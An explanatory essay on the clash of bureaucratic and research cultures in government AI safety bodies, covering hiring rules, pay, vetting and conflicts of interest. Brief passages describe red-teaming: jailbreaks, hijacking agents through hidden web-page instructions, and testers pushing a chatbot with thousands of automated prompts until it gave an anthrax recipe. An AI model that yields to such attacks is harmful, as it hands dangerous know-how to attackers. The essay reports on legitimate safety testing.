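# Bureaucratic culture and research culture in publicly funded AI safety organisations

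## What the two cultures are and where they meet

Publicly funded AI safety organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Most date from 2023 or later. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one inside the executive, and Britain also funds AI safety research through a separate agency. Many of the researchers come from universities and AI companies. They work within an administration that has its own rules for hiring, spending, making decisions and releasing information.

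These organisations therefore combine two ways of working. In a bureaucratic culture, staff follow written rules, keep records and answer through a hierarchy to ministers and legislators. In a research culture, researchers choose their questions, peers judge the answers, results are published openly, and people accept that many projects will fail. People often complain that the rules stifle research. Sociologists studied versions of this complaint for much of the twentieth century, and their accounts are more careful than the usual complaint.

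### Offices, rules and files

The standard description of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1921). In the modern system he described, each office has fixed duties and limited authority, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Trained full-time officials conduct business through written documents that the office keeps, and they apply general rules that anyone in the job can learn. Weber contrasted this with rulers who governed through companions and court servants, giving each a temporary commission with vague limits. Under bureaucracy, a citizen with a grievance against an official can appeal to the office above by a set procedure instead of having to hope for the ruler's favour.

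Weber built a model of bureaucracy that no real ministry fully matches. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on his ideas, later readers turned his name into a synonym for traditional bureaucracy.

The rules serve purposes that a research team can easily overlook. General rules make officials treat similar cases the same way. Without them, a testing body could put one company's AI model through a month of attacks and approve a rival's in an afternoon. Hiring people for their proven qualifications keeps jobs from going to friends. Written limits also protect junior staff, because the same rules bind the superior who gives the orders, as the American sociologist Robert K. Merton pointed out in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957).

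Bureaucratic rules protect public money. Weber's official keeps public funds and equipment strictly apart from private property, and in each British government department a senior official, the accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. Bureaucracy also allows democratic direction. In Merton's account, elected heads set the organisation's purposes and permanent staff work out the means, though staff can sabotage this. He relays reports of officials who withheld information from a new elected chief or overwhelmed him with papers to sign. Bureaucracy also provides continuity, since an office outlives its holder and the files let a successor carry on. If an AI safety organisation's researchers leave for an AI company at short notice, a record of who ran which test on which model, and how, keeps the results usable.

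Merton explained how rule-following in bureaucracies goes wrong. An organisation that needs reliable conduct teaches its staff to feel more strongly about following rules than the work requires, as a safety margin. Careers that reward seniority and conformity reinforce the feeling. In time, staff come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose, so they apply them even to cases the drafters never imagined. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

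His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for US citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag and lived at an American base on land to which the United States had a claim. Counting the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on a territorial question they had no authority to settle. Even this textbook case of red tape therefore reflects a sensible limit on authority, and showing that a rule harmed someone is not enough to prove that it has displaced its goal.

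### The norms of science

Merton also wrote the classic account of research culture, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He named four norms that scientists hold as moral obligations as well as useful habits. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" (Merton's quotation marks) means that findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness means that science as an institution rewards honest work and punishes fraud, whatever a scientist's private motives. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in, even on subjects that other institutions regard as settled or sacred.

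Under the norm of common ownership, secrecy counts as an offence even when the scientist gains nothing by it. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left important discoveries unpublished, perhaps out of modesty. Merton observed that his admirers still disapproved, and quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley calling such a man "selfish and anti-social".

Merton's list has much in common with Weber's. Both include impersonal standards and careers open to ability, but they differ on who judges the work. An official answers to the next office up and finally to an elected politician, whereas a scientist, in Merton's account, answers to fellow experts. Merton thought these experts' power to check results meant that scientists were policed more strictly than people in most occupations. A researcher employed by a ministry answers to both the minister, who may want a clear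 answer within days, and peers, who may want another round of controls.

Merton's four norms do not include the freedom to choose one's own research question. It appears in later work on scientists who have employers. *Job Design and Conflict* summarises a distinction that the management scholar Lotte Bailyn drew between two kinds of autonomy. Researchers have strategic autonomy if they can choose which problems to work on, and operational autonomy if they can decide how to tackle a problem once someone has chosen it. A minister who tells a team to study cyberattacks has removed some of its strategic autonomy, while an official who insists on approving each experiment has removed its operational autonomy. Arguments about "autonomy" in government laboratories often blur the two, although the case for a minister choosing the topic is much stronger than the case for an official choosing the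 method.

Researchers put up with employers because they need their equipment. Merton remarked that a physicist does not ordinarily own a cyclotron and so must work for an organisation that does. AI researchers similarly need large computing clusters and access to models that belong to private companies.

### Stable work and changing work

Merton explained how rules outlast their usefulness but said less about where they work well. Burns and Stalker studied British firms coping with new technology, and argued in *The Management of Innovation* (1961) that this depends on how fast conditions change. In stable conditions a "mechanistic" system does well. It divides the work into precisely defined jobs, gathers knowledge at the top and sends instructions down. When conditions keep changing, problems arise that are nobody's job, and an "organic" system copes better. People in it redefine their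 tasks by talking to one another, and whoever knows most about a problem takes the lead on it.

A design engineer gave an example of the mechanistic form under strain. His colleagues would hand a finished design to the production department and consider it done. Features that the designers had thought unimportant then caused faults, and the two departments passed the responsibility back and forth. By that time the designers were busy with other work, and they saw a report of a fault as a nuisance from someone who could not do his own job.

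Burns and Stalker found that the organic form makes people anxious, because nobody is quite sure what others expect of them, and that most managers at times wish for more structure. They did not conclude that it is better than the mechanistic form. They described the two as ends of a scale, with many firms in between and some using both at once. On this view, a government body could handle payroll and security vetting mechanistically and its research organically.

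The fit with government is still imperfect. In an organic firm, authority goes by consensus to the best-informed person, who may be quite junior. Unlike the firms Burns and Stalker studied, a government department has a minister who must answer to a legislature for what it does, and legislators do not have to accept "the person who knew most decided" as an answer.

### The organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has no legal powers over companies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), its founding document, states that the institute is not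 a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. The department announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It works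 through voluntary agreements and standards and cannot compel developers to do anything.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of January 2024. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many other products. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, it can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. One of its six units deals with AI safety, and others deal with compliance, innovation and health, so its safety researchers work in the same organisation as lawyers and officials whose task is to promote AI.

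The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is also British and sponsored by DSIT, but it is an arm's-length body, so ministers do not control its daily decisions. Parliament provided for it in a 2022 act, and it started work in January 2023. It funds outside teams to attempt research that is likely to fail but valuable if it succeeds, and it does not regulate anyone. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, has funded work on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

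### What the researchers do

Much of the technical work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In a cyber evaluation, for example, testers might give a model a program with a known weakness and a set of ordinary hacking tools, then record how far it gets alone or with a person helping. An uplift study compares a group of people who attempt a task with the model's help to a group who attempt it without, to estimate how much the model adds. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists both kinds among its teams' work.

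Such a test does not certify that a model is safe. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools.

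Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, when findings can still change the safeguards or the launch. Both AISI and CAISI test models at this stage. NIST states that companies take part in the American tests voluntarily. The developer is therefore doing the testers a favour, and the testers see commercial secrets that they cannot treat as common property in Merton's sense.

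Other staff try to break safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and for ways to hijack an AI agent, such as by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as people intend and how to make them more reliable. The AI Security Institute pairs this with research on control, which covers ways to oversee a system even if it is somewhat misaligned. This work is the least like testing, because nobody has a settled method for it and a team can spend a year on an approach that fails.

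Universities and companies do these things too, but the British institute's founding document gives two reasons for governments to do them as well. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. For both reasons, the work needs scientists and an official setting, with vetting, records and independence from the companies.

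The argument for giving those scientists unusual freedom starts with the need for speed. New models arrive every few months, and a test plan that took a year to approve would describe a product that few people still used. CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team therefore builds infrastructure for quick-turnaround evaluations. By Burns and Stalker's reasoning, these conditions suit an organic structure. But comparing this year's model with last year's requires running the same test in the same way twice and keeping the paperwork, so the need for speed is a stronger argument for quick decisions about what to test than for loose testing procedures.

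When experts still disagree about how to measure something, a superior who chooses the method in advance is likely to choose the wrong one. Methods for uplift studies are still unsettled, and NIST has a draft document on how to conduct them open for public comment until 22 February 2027. A comment period is a bureaucratic procedure, with a deadline and a docket, but it also lets outside experts criticise a method before an agency adopts it, which is close to what Merton meant by organised scepticism.

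The shortage of qualified people supports giving researchers autonomy only as a way to recruit them. Researchers who can choose among employers can insist on freedom, and a body that refuses may lose them. Higher pay might also attract them, and the work itself might go equally well under closer direction.

### How much of the friction is cultural

The claim that the two cultures clash in these organisations, and that the clash harms the work, is a hypothesis. The nearest precedent, the large laboratories that American companies built after the Second World War, gives it mixed support. Sociologists expected trouble in these laboratories, and *Scientists in industry: Conflict and accommodation* (Kornhauser, 1962) became the standard work on the subject. Kornhauser described strain over the goals of research, control of the work, incentives and influence. For example, firms rewarded good employees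 by putting them in charge of others, so a chemist who wanted promotion had to give up the laboratory work that earned other chemists' respect. Some firms responded by creating a second career ladder, on which a senior researcher could gain rank and pay without managing anyone.

Later writers have tended to focus on the conflict. *Work roles and careers of R&D scientists* (2005), citing Kornhauser among others, still treated the tension between scientific objectives and industrial goals as inherent. Evidence from inside the laboratories showed less conflict. In *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* (1965), Todd La Porte looked for seven likely sources of strain between scientists and managers at an industrial laboratory and found only two. He attributed the absence of the other five partly to the separation of the main roles and partly to the similar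 backgrounds and attitudes of the two groups. That similarity may well be missing where a career civil servant manages someone recruited from an AI company.

In a follow-up, *Functional Contributions of Bootlegging and Entrepreneurship in Research Organizations*, La Porte and Wood (1969) surveyed 307 scientists at an industrial, a university and a military laboratory, each with about 4,000 staff. They asked about opportunities for "bootlegging" (research that the laboratory's contract does not specify) and for seeking funds for one's own projects. Scientists with frequent opportunities for either were more likely to report conditions they valued, such as choosing their own research and contributing to knowledge. The difference was in the predicted direction in 34 of 36 comparisons.

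The result is weaker than the count implies, because all 36 comparisons draw on the same people and so are not independent. Far fewer of the differences were statistically significant individually. The scientists were also reporting their own perceptions, and those who were content may have seen more opportunity for that reason. Still, the study makes it plausible that a little slack relieves a good deal of strain. The remedy is awkward in government because financial controls exist to stop people spending money on purposes that nobody approved. Boshoff (1980) reviewed the wider literature and described a fundamental conflict between professionals' values and employers' demands, but then had to explain why the empirical findings contradicted one another.

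For the AI bodies, there are rival explanations that have little to do with culture. A team may lack computing power because purchasing is slow, or because the legislature voted too little money. In autumn 2026 every team on CAISSI's careers page was closed to applicants, which could have been because of a hiring freeze, a small budget or a lack of vacancies.

Researchers can mistake political decisions for bureaucratic ones. When the American center dropped "safety" from its name, MeriTalk quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement, in which he complained about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. A researcher whose project ended after such a change would have reason to be angry, but the cause would be an elected government choosing a new direction, which civil-service procedure is supposed to allow.

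A lack of legal power is the cause most easily mistaken for bureaucratic culture. If a developer delivers a model three days before launch, the evaluation will be rushed, and reforming civil-service hiring or spending rules will not give the evaluators more time. Comparing the organisations helps to separate the two causes. The EU AI Office can demand what AISI and CAISI must request, but it also belongs to a large, rule-bound administration. If its safety researchers complain of the same delays as their British and American colleagues, a lack of legal power cannot be the whole explanation.

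## Hiring, pay and job security

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British government departments to choose new civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets the rules for these competitions. The rules bind every department, so they also apply when AISI, which is part of DSIT, hires researchers.

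### From vacancy to start date

The department first finds the money for a post and decides on its grade, which largely determines the pay. Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, it then sets up a selection panel of at least two people, usually chaired by a civil servant. The chair must approve the role description, selection criteria, timetable, pay and advertising plan before the department can advertise the job. Anyone may then apply.

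Panel members must declare any prior knowledge of an applicant, and they will often have some in a field as small as AI safety. They assess every candidate against the published criteria, rank those who could do the job and recommend the top candidate. If that person declines, the department must either work down the list in order or close the competition. The chair records the result and the evidence for it.

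Security checks come next. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of September 2026, requires a criminal record check and a basic personnel check before appointment. Some posts need deeper vetting. According to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, candidates usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain for the two middle levels of vetting, and ten for the highest.

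In 2024 AISI approached the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help with hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) records that the people AISI wanted normally go from application to onboarding in one week at other employers. That figure is probably at the fast end of the range, since it was used to support a request for special treatment. AISI's research candidates can face six stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders, which would be hard to fit into a week. Still, an employer that takes months will lose people to one that takes two or three weeks.

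Much of the delay in hiring comes from departmental habit rather than law, and a determined department could change its habits by itself. The Recruitment Principles set no minimum advertising period and do not require an interview. AISI tells applicants that its interviews follow civil-service requirements without the rigid answer formats that many departments use.

The ranking is harder to get around. A department must give the job to the best applicant, so it has to assess them all before making an offer, whereas a company can hire each candidate who meets its standard as they come. Even when a department recruits continuously, it cannot hire someone who did less well than a candidate it rejected. A candidate whose company offer expires on Friday cannot wait for the department's closing date. The department also cannot easily outbid the company, because it needs the Commission's approval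 to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary. Approval is required because advertising the higher salary might have attracted better applicants.

### Exceptions and Class Approvals

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify this, or if a government employment scheme requires it. The Commission has defined ten such exceptions. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments of up to two years, where the need is so urgent or the job so short that a full competition would be impracticable or disproportionate. Exception 4 covers people with scarce specialist skills, also for up to two years.

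Departments can use these exceptions on their own authority for most jobs. They need the Commission's prior approval for appointments at Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service (director level) and for any other job that pays as much. The salary threshold was £88,000 in 2018. AISI's hires often reach it, because a research engineer who manages nobody can earn a director's salary. Without a special arrangement, AISI would have to apply to the Commission separately for each such hire by exception.

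Under a Class Approval, the department gets permission for a set number of appointments of a certain kind before it knows whom it will appoint. (A "bulk" approval covers people the department has already named.) DSIT's business case was that AISI had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and that the government lacked the AI skills it needed. The Commission began with a pilot for a small number of recruits. It set conditions on the type of role and on how AISI chose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission let DSIT make more exceptions, a result it calls "earned autonomy".

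The pilot probably saved AISI time more than it changed whom the institute could hire. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reported 461 requests concerning exceptions in 2024 to 2025, of which it refused only eight. Of the 126 requests for new appointments at or above the director threshold, it refused none and approved 12 in part. Without the pilot, AISI would very likely still have hired most of its people through individual requests, if they had been willing to wait. It is unclear how long they would have waited, because the Commission only began publishing its processing times in August 2026.

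Individual applications for exceptions remain common across government. The Commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, compared with 453 in the same months of 2024, according to *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025) by Kate Owen, its chief executive.

The faster route comes with public disclosure. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) gives each appointee's name, job and contract length, except where confidentiality prevents it. Of the 33 people listed for April to September 2025, 15 are at AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several software engineers. All 15 have 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1. The other 18 are secondees on loan from outside employers, and 12 of them are lawyers at the competition regulator.

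The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One lets the Ministry of Defence bring Australian personnel into Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years. Another let the Central Digital and Data Office take in outside digital specialists for up to two years each. Both also concern secondees. On the published evidence, AISI is unusual in using class approvals to build up its own staff.

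The exception also limits appointments to two years, which gives an alignment researcher time for perhaps one failed approach. The terms of people AISI hired in spring 2025 end around spring 2027. The Commission usually allows longer stays. In 2024–25 it approved in full 41 of 49 requests to extend appointments at or above the director threshold. But departments can make temporary staff permanent without a new open competition only in junior administrative grades, so a researcher who wants a permanent job must eventually win the kind of competition that the exception avoided.

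### The case for open competition

Open competition guards against patronage, which is still a danger. In summer 2024, just after a change of government, several appointments by exception drew public attention, and the Civil Service Commission reviewed those that departments had made on their own authority. It found fewer than usual for such a period and was largely satisfied with how departments handled them, though some cases lacked a full justification for the appointment or its length. A year later, about half of the organisations it regulates had fully carried out its recommendations, according to the Commission's *Exceptions*. In June 2026 the Commission wrote to the Home Office about a "fundamental" breach, the most serious kind, because special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, had been involved in a recruitment campaign.

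The more likely problem at AISI is recruiting from too small a group. Many AI safety researchers have worked at the same few companies, and an institute that hires fast will tend to hire people its staff already know. Technical tests screen out incompetent applicants but don't reach better candidates who never heard about the job. AISI reduces this risk by advertising research posts publicly. It also has a particular reason to want its hiring to look fair, because companies may one day dispute its findings about their models.

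Formally open competitions can still favour insiders. In 2024–25 the Commission's members chaired 166 competitions for senior posts, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants, up from 65% the year before. Insiders may have been better qualified to run parts of the government, but the Commission's auditors also found departments using selection criteria that disadvantaged outsiders, and assessing candidates on criteria missing from the advertisement. A body that needs people from AI companies has good reason to be wary of the standard process, even if it accepts the principle behind it.

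The conditions on Class Approvals look like a reasonable compromise. They drop the public ranking of all candidates but keep the structured assessment, the outside monitor and the published names. They would work less well if many bodies used them, because the Commission would have to check far more appointments after they were made.

### Pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes most of its technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000, adding a "technical allowance" to a more ordinary civil-service salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement that was open in November 2026, splits the top salary of £145,000 into a base of £76,475 and an allowance of £68,525. Pay depends on experience and the scope of the role. The institute recruits scientists at junior, senior, staff and principal levels, which resemble the second career ladder in some postwar company laboratories.

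The allowance is worth less than the same amount of salary because AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. At the top level in the September advertisement, the contribution came to about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be on the full £145,000. By November the base for that level had risen by £1,870 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, which left total pay unchanged and slightly increased the pension contribution.

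The maximum salary at the AI Security Institute is £145,000, or about $195,000, for everyone except senior leaders, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Senior leaders can earn more. In its *Research Director* advertisement, the institute offered to consider a salary above the usual range.

The EU AI Office pays less than AISI, offering between $55,000 and $120,000 in job advertisements around September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is narrower than these figures suggest. The office also has less room to negotiate, because its pay scales are rigid and it has no equivalent of AISI's allowance.

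Neither body pays nearly as much as the leading AI developers. Transformer reported that many of the developers' technical staff have seven-figure packages and a few have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who takes AISI's top salary instead of $1 million a year earns about four-fifths less. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages.

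### What researchers accept instead of money

Economists have measured how much pay scientists will give up for freedom. In the best-known study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern asked biologists finishing their postdoctoral training about all the job offers they had received, and compared each person's offers with one another. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered roughly a quarter less. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which makes a simple comparison of salaries misleading.

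Stern's sample was small and came from one discipline. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach tested the idea by asking more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students, all close to the job market, how they would trade pay against permission to publish. Most preferred jobs that allowed publishing, but the extra pay students wanted for giving it up ranged from little or none to a large amount.

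A willingness to accept a quarter less pay would explain why someone turned down $260,000 from a company to earn AISI's $195,000, but not why anyone turned down $1 million. People who did so must have had other reasons as well, and some of them described their time at AISI to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". AISI appeals to such motives in its advertisements by promising influence on government decisions, access to several companies' models before release, opportunities to publish and freedom from product pressure.

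Sauermann and Roach's finding implies that a body's early success in hiring at a given salary is a poor guide to how many more researchers that salary will attract. The first recruits are likely to be those who care most about the mission or the freedom. To double its staff, the body must persuade people who care less about these things and more about money. If it recruits on the promise of freedom, each restriction of that freedom also makes its jobs less attractive at the same salary.

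### Nationality and the EU AI Office

AISI can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's ordinary nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. The residence requirements for vetting still keep some recent arrivals out of sensitive work. NIST, by contrast, requires US citizenship for jobs at CAISI and expects staff to work in person.

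The EU AI Office recruits EU citizens. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027. The posts were for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, mainly in the units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance. Applicants needed thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. They had to fill in the office's form by 8 September 2026 and register in the database of the EU's central recruitment service.

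Applicants then wait for a vacancy. When one arises, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to sit computer-based multiple-choice tests or come to an interview. Passing the tests does not entitle a candidate to a job. The first contract lasts a year and can be extended up to a total of six years, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the 2027 budget does not provide for it. These conditions would probably deter many AI researchers who have other offers.

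Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, told Transformer that hiring took several months and that candidates took other jobs in the meantime. Transformer also described pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this and attributed it to an unspoken political wish for a mix of perspectives.

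The most visible vacancies were in senior posts. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in November and December 2024. Months later it had received dozens of applications but had not appointed anyone, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. In September 2025, a month after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, the post was still vacant and the AI safety unit still had no head.

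Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had warned about both posts in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a few months after the office's creation. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist, and that without a respected one the office would struggle to attract others. They noted that the British and American institutes had quickly hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. They also mentioned a suspicion that the Commission's internal rules prevented it from recruiting externally, though the later public advertisement suggests otherwise.

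The Commission said it would prefer a European for the adviser's post. Its choice of Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist had caused a row in 2023. The job would have given her a say in fines on American technology companies. She withdrew after criticism from France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and others. EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the Union in some circumstances, so the obstacle was political. The preference has some justification, because a regulator that can fine foreign companies needs the public to trust its officials' loyalties. This matters less for AISI, which cannot fine anyone.

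The rules do not explain all of the EU office's trouble. It had more than 125 staff by then, had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, but it also began with more than twice the money. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. Faster procedures would not change that. At least two people left the EU office for AISI in 2025. They had already passed the EU's tests and met its citizenship rule, so something other than the hiring process drew them away.

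### Probation and the American layoffs

Weber's official typically had a job for life, which made up for a modest salary. Specialists in the new AI bodies often get a salary that is modest by the standards of their field, without the security. The insecurity comes from fixed-term contracts in Britain and the EU, while in the United States it came from probation.

New employees at US agencies typically spend a year on probation, during which they are easier to dismiss. This lets an agency correct a hiring mistake before the employee gains strong protection. Probation normally affects a small part of the workforce at any time, but in a new organisation it affects nearly everyone.

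In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at staff on probation. These included most of the staff at the US AI Safety Institute, as Meyer explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025), and many of the people running a semiconductor subsidy programme. Even the best measurement scientist at the new institute could have had less protection than an average one with ten years at NIST.

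The figure of 500 referred to planned job cuts, not to the number of people who lost their jobs. The institute survived as CAISI, though some commentators had expected it to collapse. The threat alone could still hurt recruitment, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a company for the government would now have to allow for being dismissed within months for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

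Strong job protection in government makes it hard to remove a weak researcher, but it also prevents a new administration from quickly dismissing much of a laboratory's staff. Flexible hiring without some such protection leaves staff vulnerable to political dismissal.

### Conflicts of interest

Short contracts and hiring from industry also create a risk of conflicts of interest. Much of the relevant experience is in the companies whose models the institutes test. Staff join from those companies, sometimes with shares in them, and many will go back.

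Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right.

Hogarth's sale shows why such rules are worth having despite their drawbacks. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings. If its chair had owned part of Anthropic, competitors could have dismissed a favourable result as self-interest, and an unfavourable one might have looked like an attempt to prove his independence, however good the tests were. But few people can afford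 to sell as he did, and a researcher whose savings are mostly shares in an AI company may decide to stay there.

Selling shares also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by the prospect of a future job. Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to stop officials from favouring a company in the hope of a job there, former officials from exploiting contacts or sensitive information, and companies from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who has seen their competitors' secrets. The rules cover people on fixed-term contracts, and apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves and normally for one year after anyone else does.

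Staff below the top ranks need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, which an AISI tester would easily meet. Someone who had tested models from Anthropic and Google would have to apply before joining OpenAI, because they had access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. They would also have to apply before joining Anthropic, because they had official dealings with the company. The tester should not accept either job until the department agrees, and the department can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on the new work for up to two years from the person's final day.

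In practice the conditions can be light. DSIT (2026) published its decisions on four people who left between January and March 2026. Its head of AI incubation finished on 31 March and started at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, on 13 April. The department told him not to use privileged information and banned him from lobbying the government for a year. None of the four had to serve a formal waiting period, but none was joining a frontier AI developer, the case where a delay would be easiest to justify.

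The rules may become stricter. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, called for stronger controls and said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches (Allott, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). In September the Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments apply the rules below the most senior levels, and in November it published a review of the rules for senior staff.

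For AISI the length of any waiting period matters most. An AI researcher's knowledge goes out of date quickly, and six months without work would put off many people who might otherwise join for two years. The existing rules partly address this by saying that a department should try to find the person other work during the wait. If it has none, it can consider paying compensation after consulting the Cabinet Office. Compensation would probably cost less than matching the salary the researcher gave up to join.

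## Combining researchers, practitioners and civil servants

People from several professions work together in an AI safety institute, and they have different standards for good work. In spring 2026 The New York Times watched four AISI staff try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a step-by-step recipe.

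Red-teamers attack systems to find their weak points, so they count breaking a safeguard as a success. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the paper that they "try really hard to get the answers out". The time an attack takes also matters. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

A biologist would want to know whether the recipe would work, because one that sounds confident but doesn't work is far less dangerous. A machine-learning researcher would ask how often the attack succeeds and whether it works on other models. An engineer would hope to reuse the attack software on the next model without rewriting it. CAISI also employs measurement scientists, and according to NIST, one of the centre's teams checks the tests themselves, including whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

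Policy officials have to turn the result into a decision, so they want to know what a minister should do about it, how soon, and whom the government may tell. Grama and Thomas list the skills this takes in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*: knowing how Parliament works, understanding what ministers need and getting things through a complicated institution. Operations staff hire people, run the budget and keep sensitive material secure, and colleagues tend to notice their work only when it goes wrong.

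The professions also need one another to make results understandable. AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The time estimate gives a minister a much better sense of the attack's scale than the number of steps does, and producing it requires people who know how hackers work.

A dispute with Parliament in 2026 shows how seriously officials can fail by standards that a researcher might overlook. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. It got no confirmation until September, when AISI proposed a date on which MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told AISI's director that Parliament did not expect public institutions to behave this way, and demanded a reply within about a week. AISI had some excuse, because its director was new and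 the government had announced in July that it was breaking up DSIT and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (*Machinery of Government changes*). But the public pays officials to answer Parliament as part of their job, and excellent research does not make up for failing to do so.

### Generalists and specialists

The British civil service has long argued about how much its officials need to know about their subjects. The best-known attack on its habits is *The Civil Service* (1968), the report of the government-appointed Fulton Committee. The committee complained that the service still followed "the philosophy of the amateur", in which the ideal administrator was a gifted layman who moved often between jobs and could take a practical view of any problem. People in key posts rarely stayed for more than two or three years.

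The committee traced this ideal to two reports of 1854, which proposed competitive examinations to replace a system full of nepotism. One, on the service that governed India, praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing related to their future work. The other described advantages in more relevant subjects, such as political economy, but this difference was lost as the services grew. The cult of the generalist thus grew up alongside open competition, which protects the civil service from patronage but does not require a preference for generalists.

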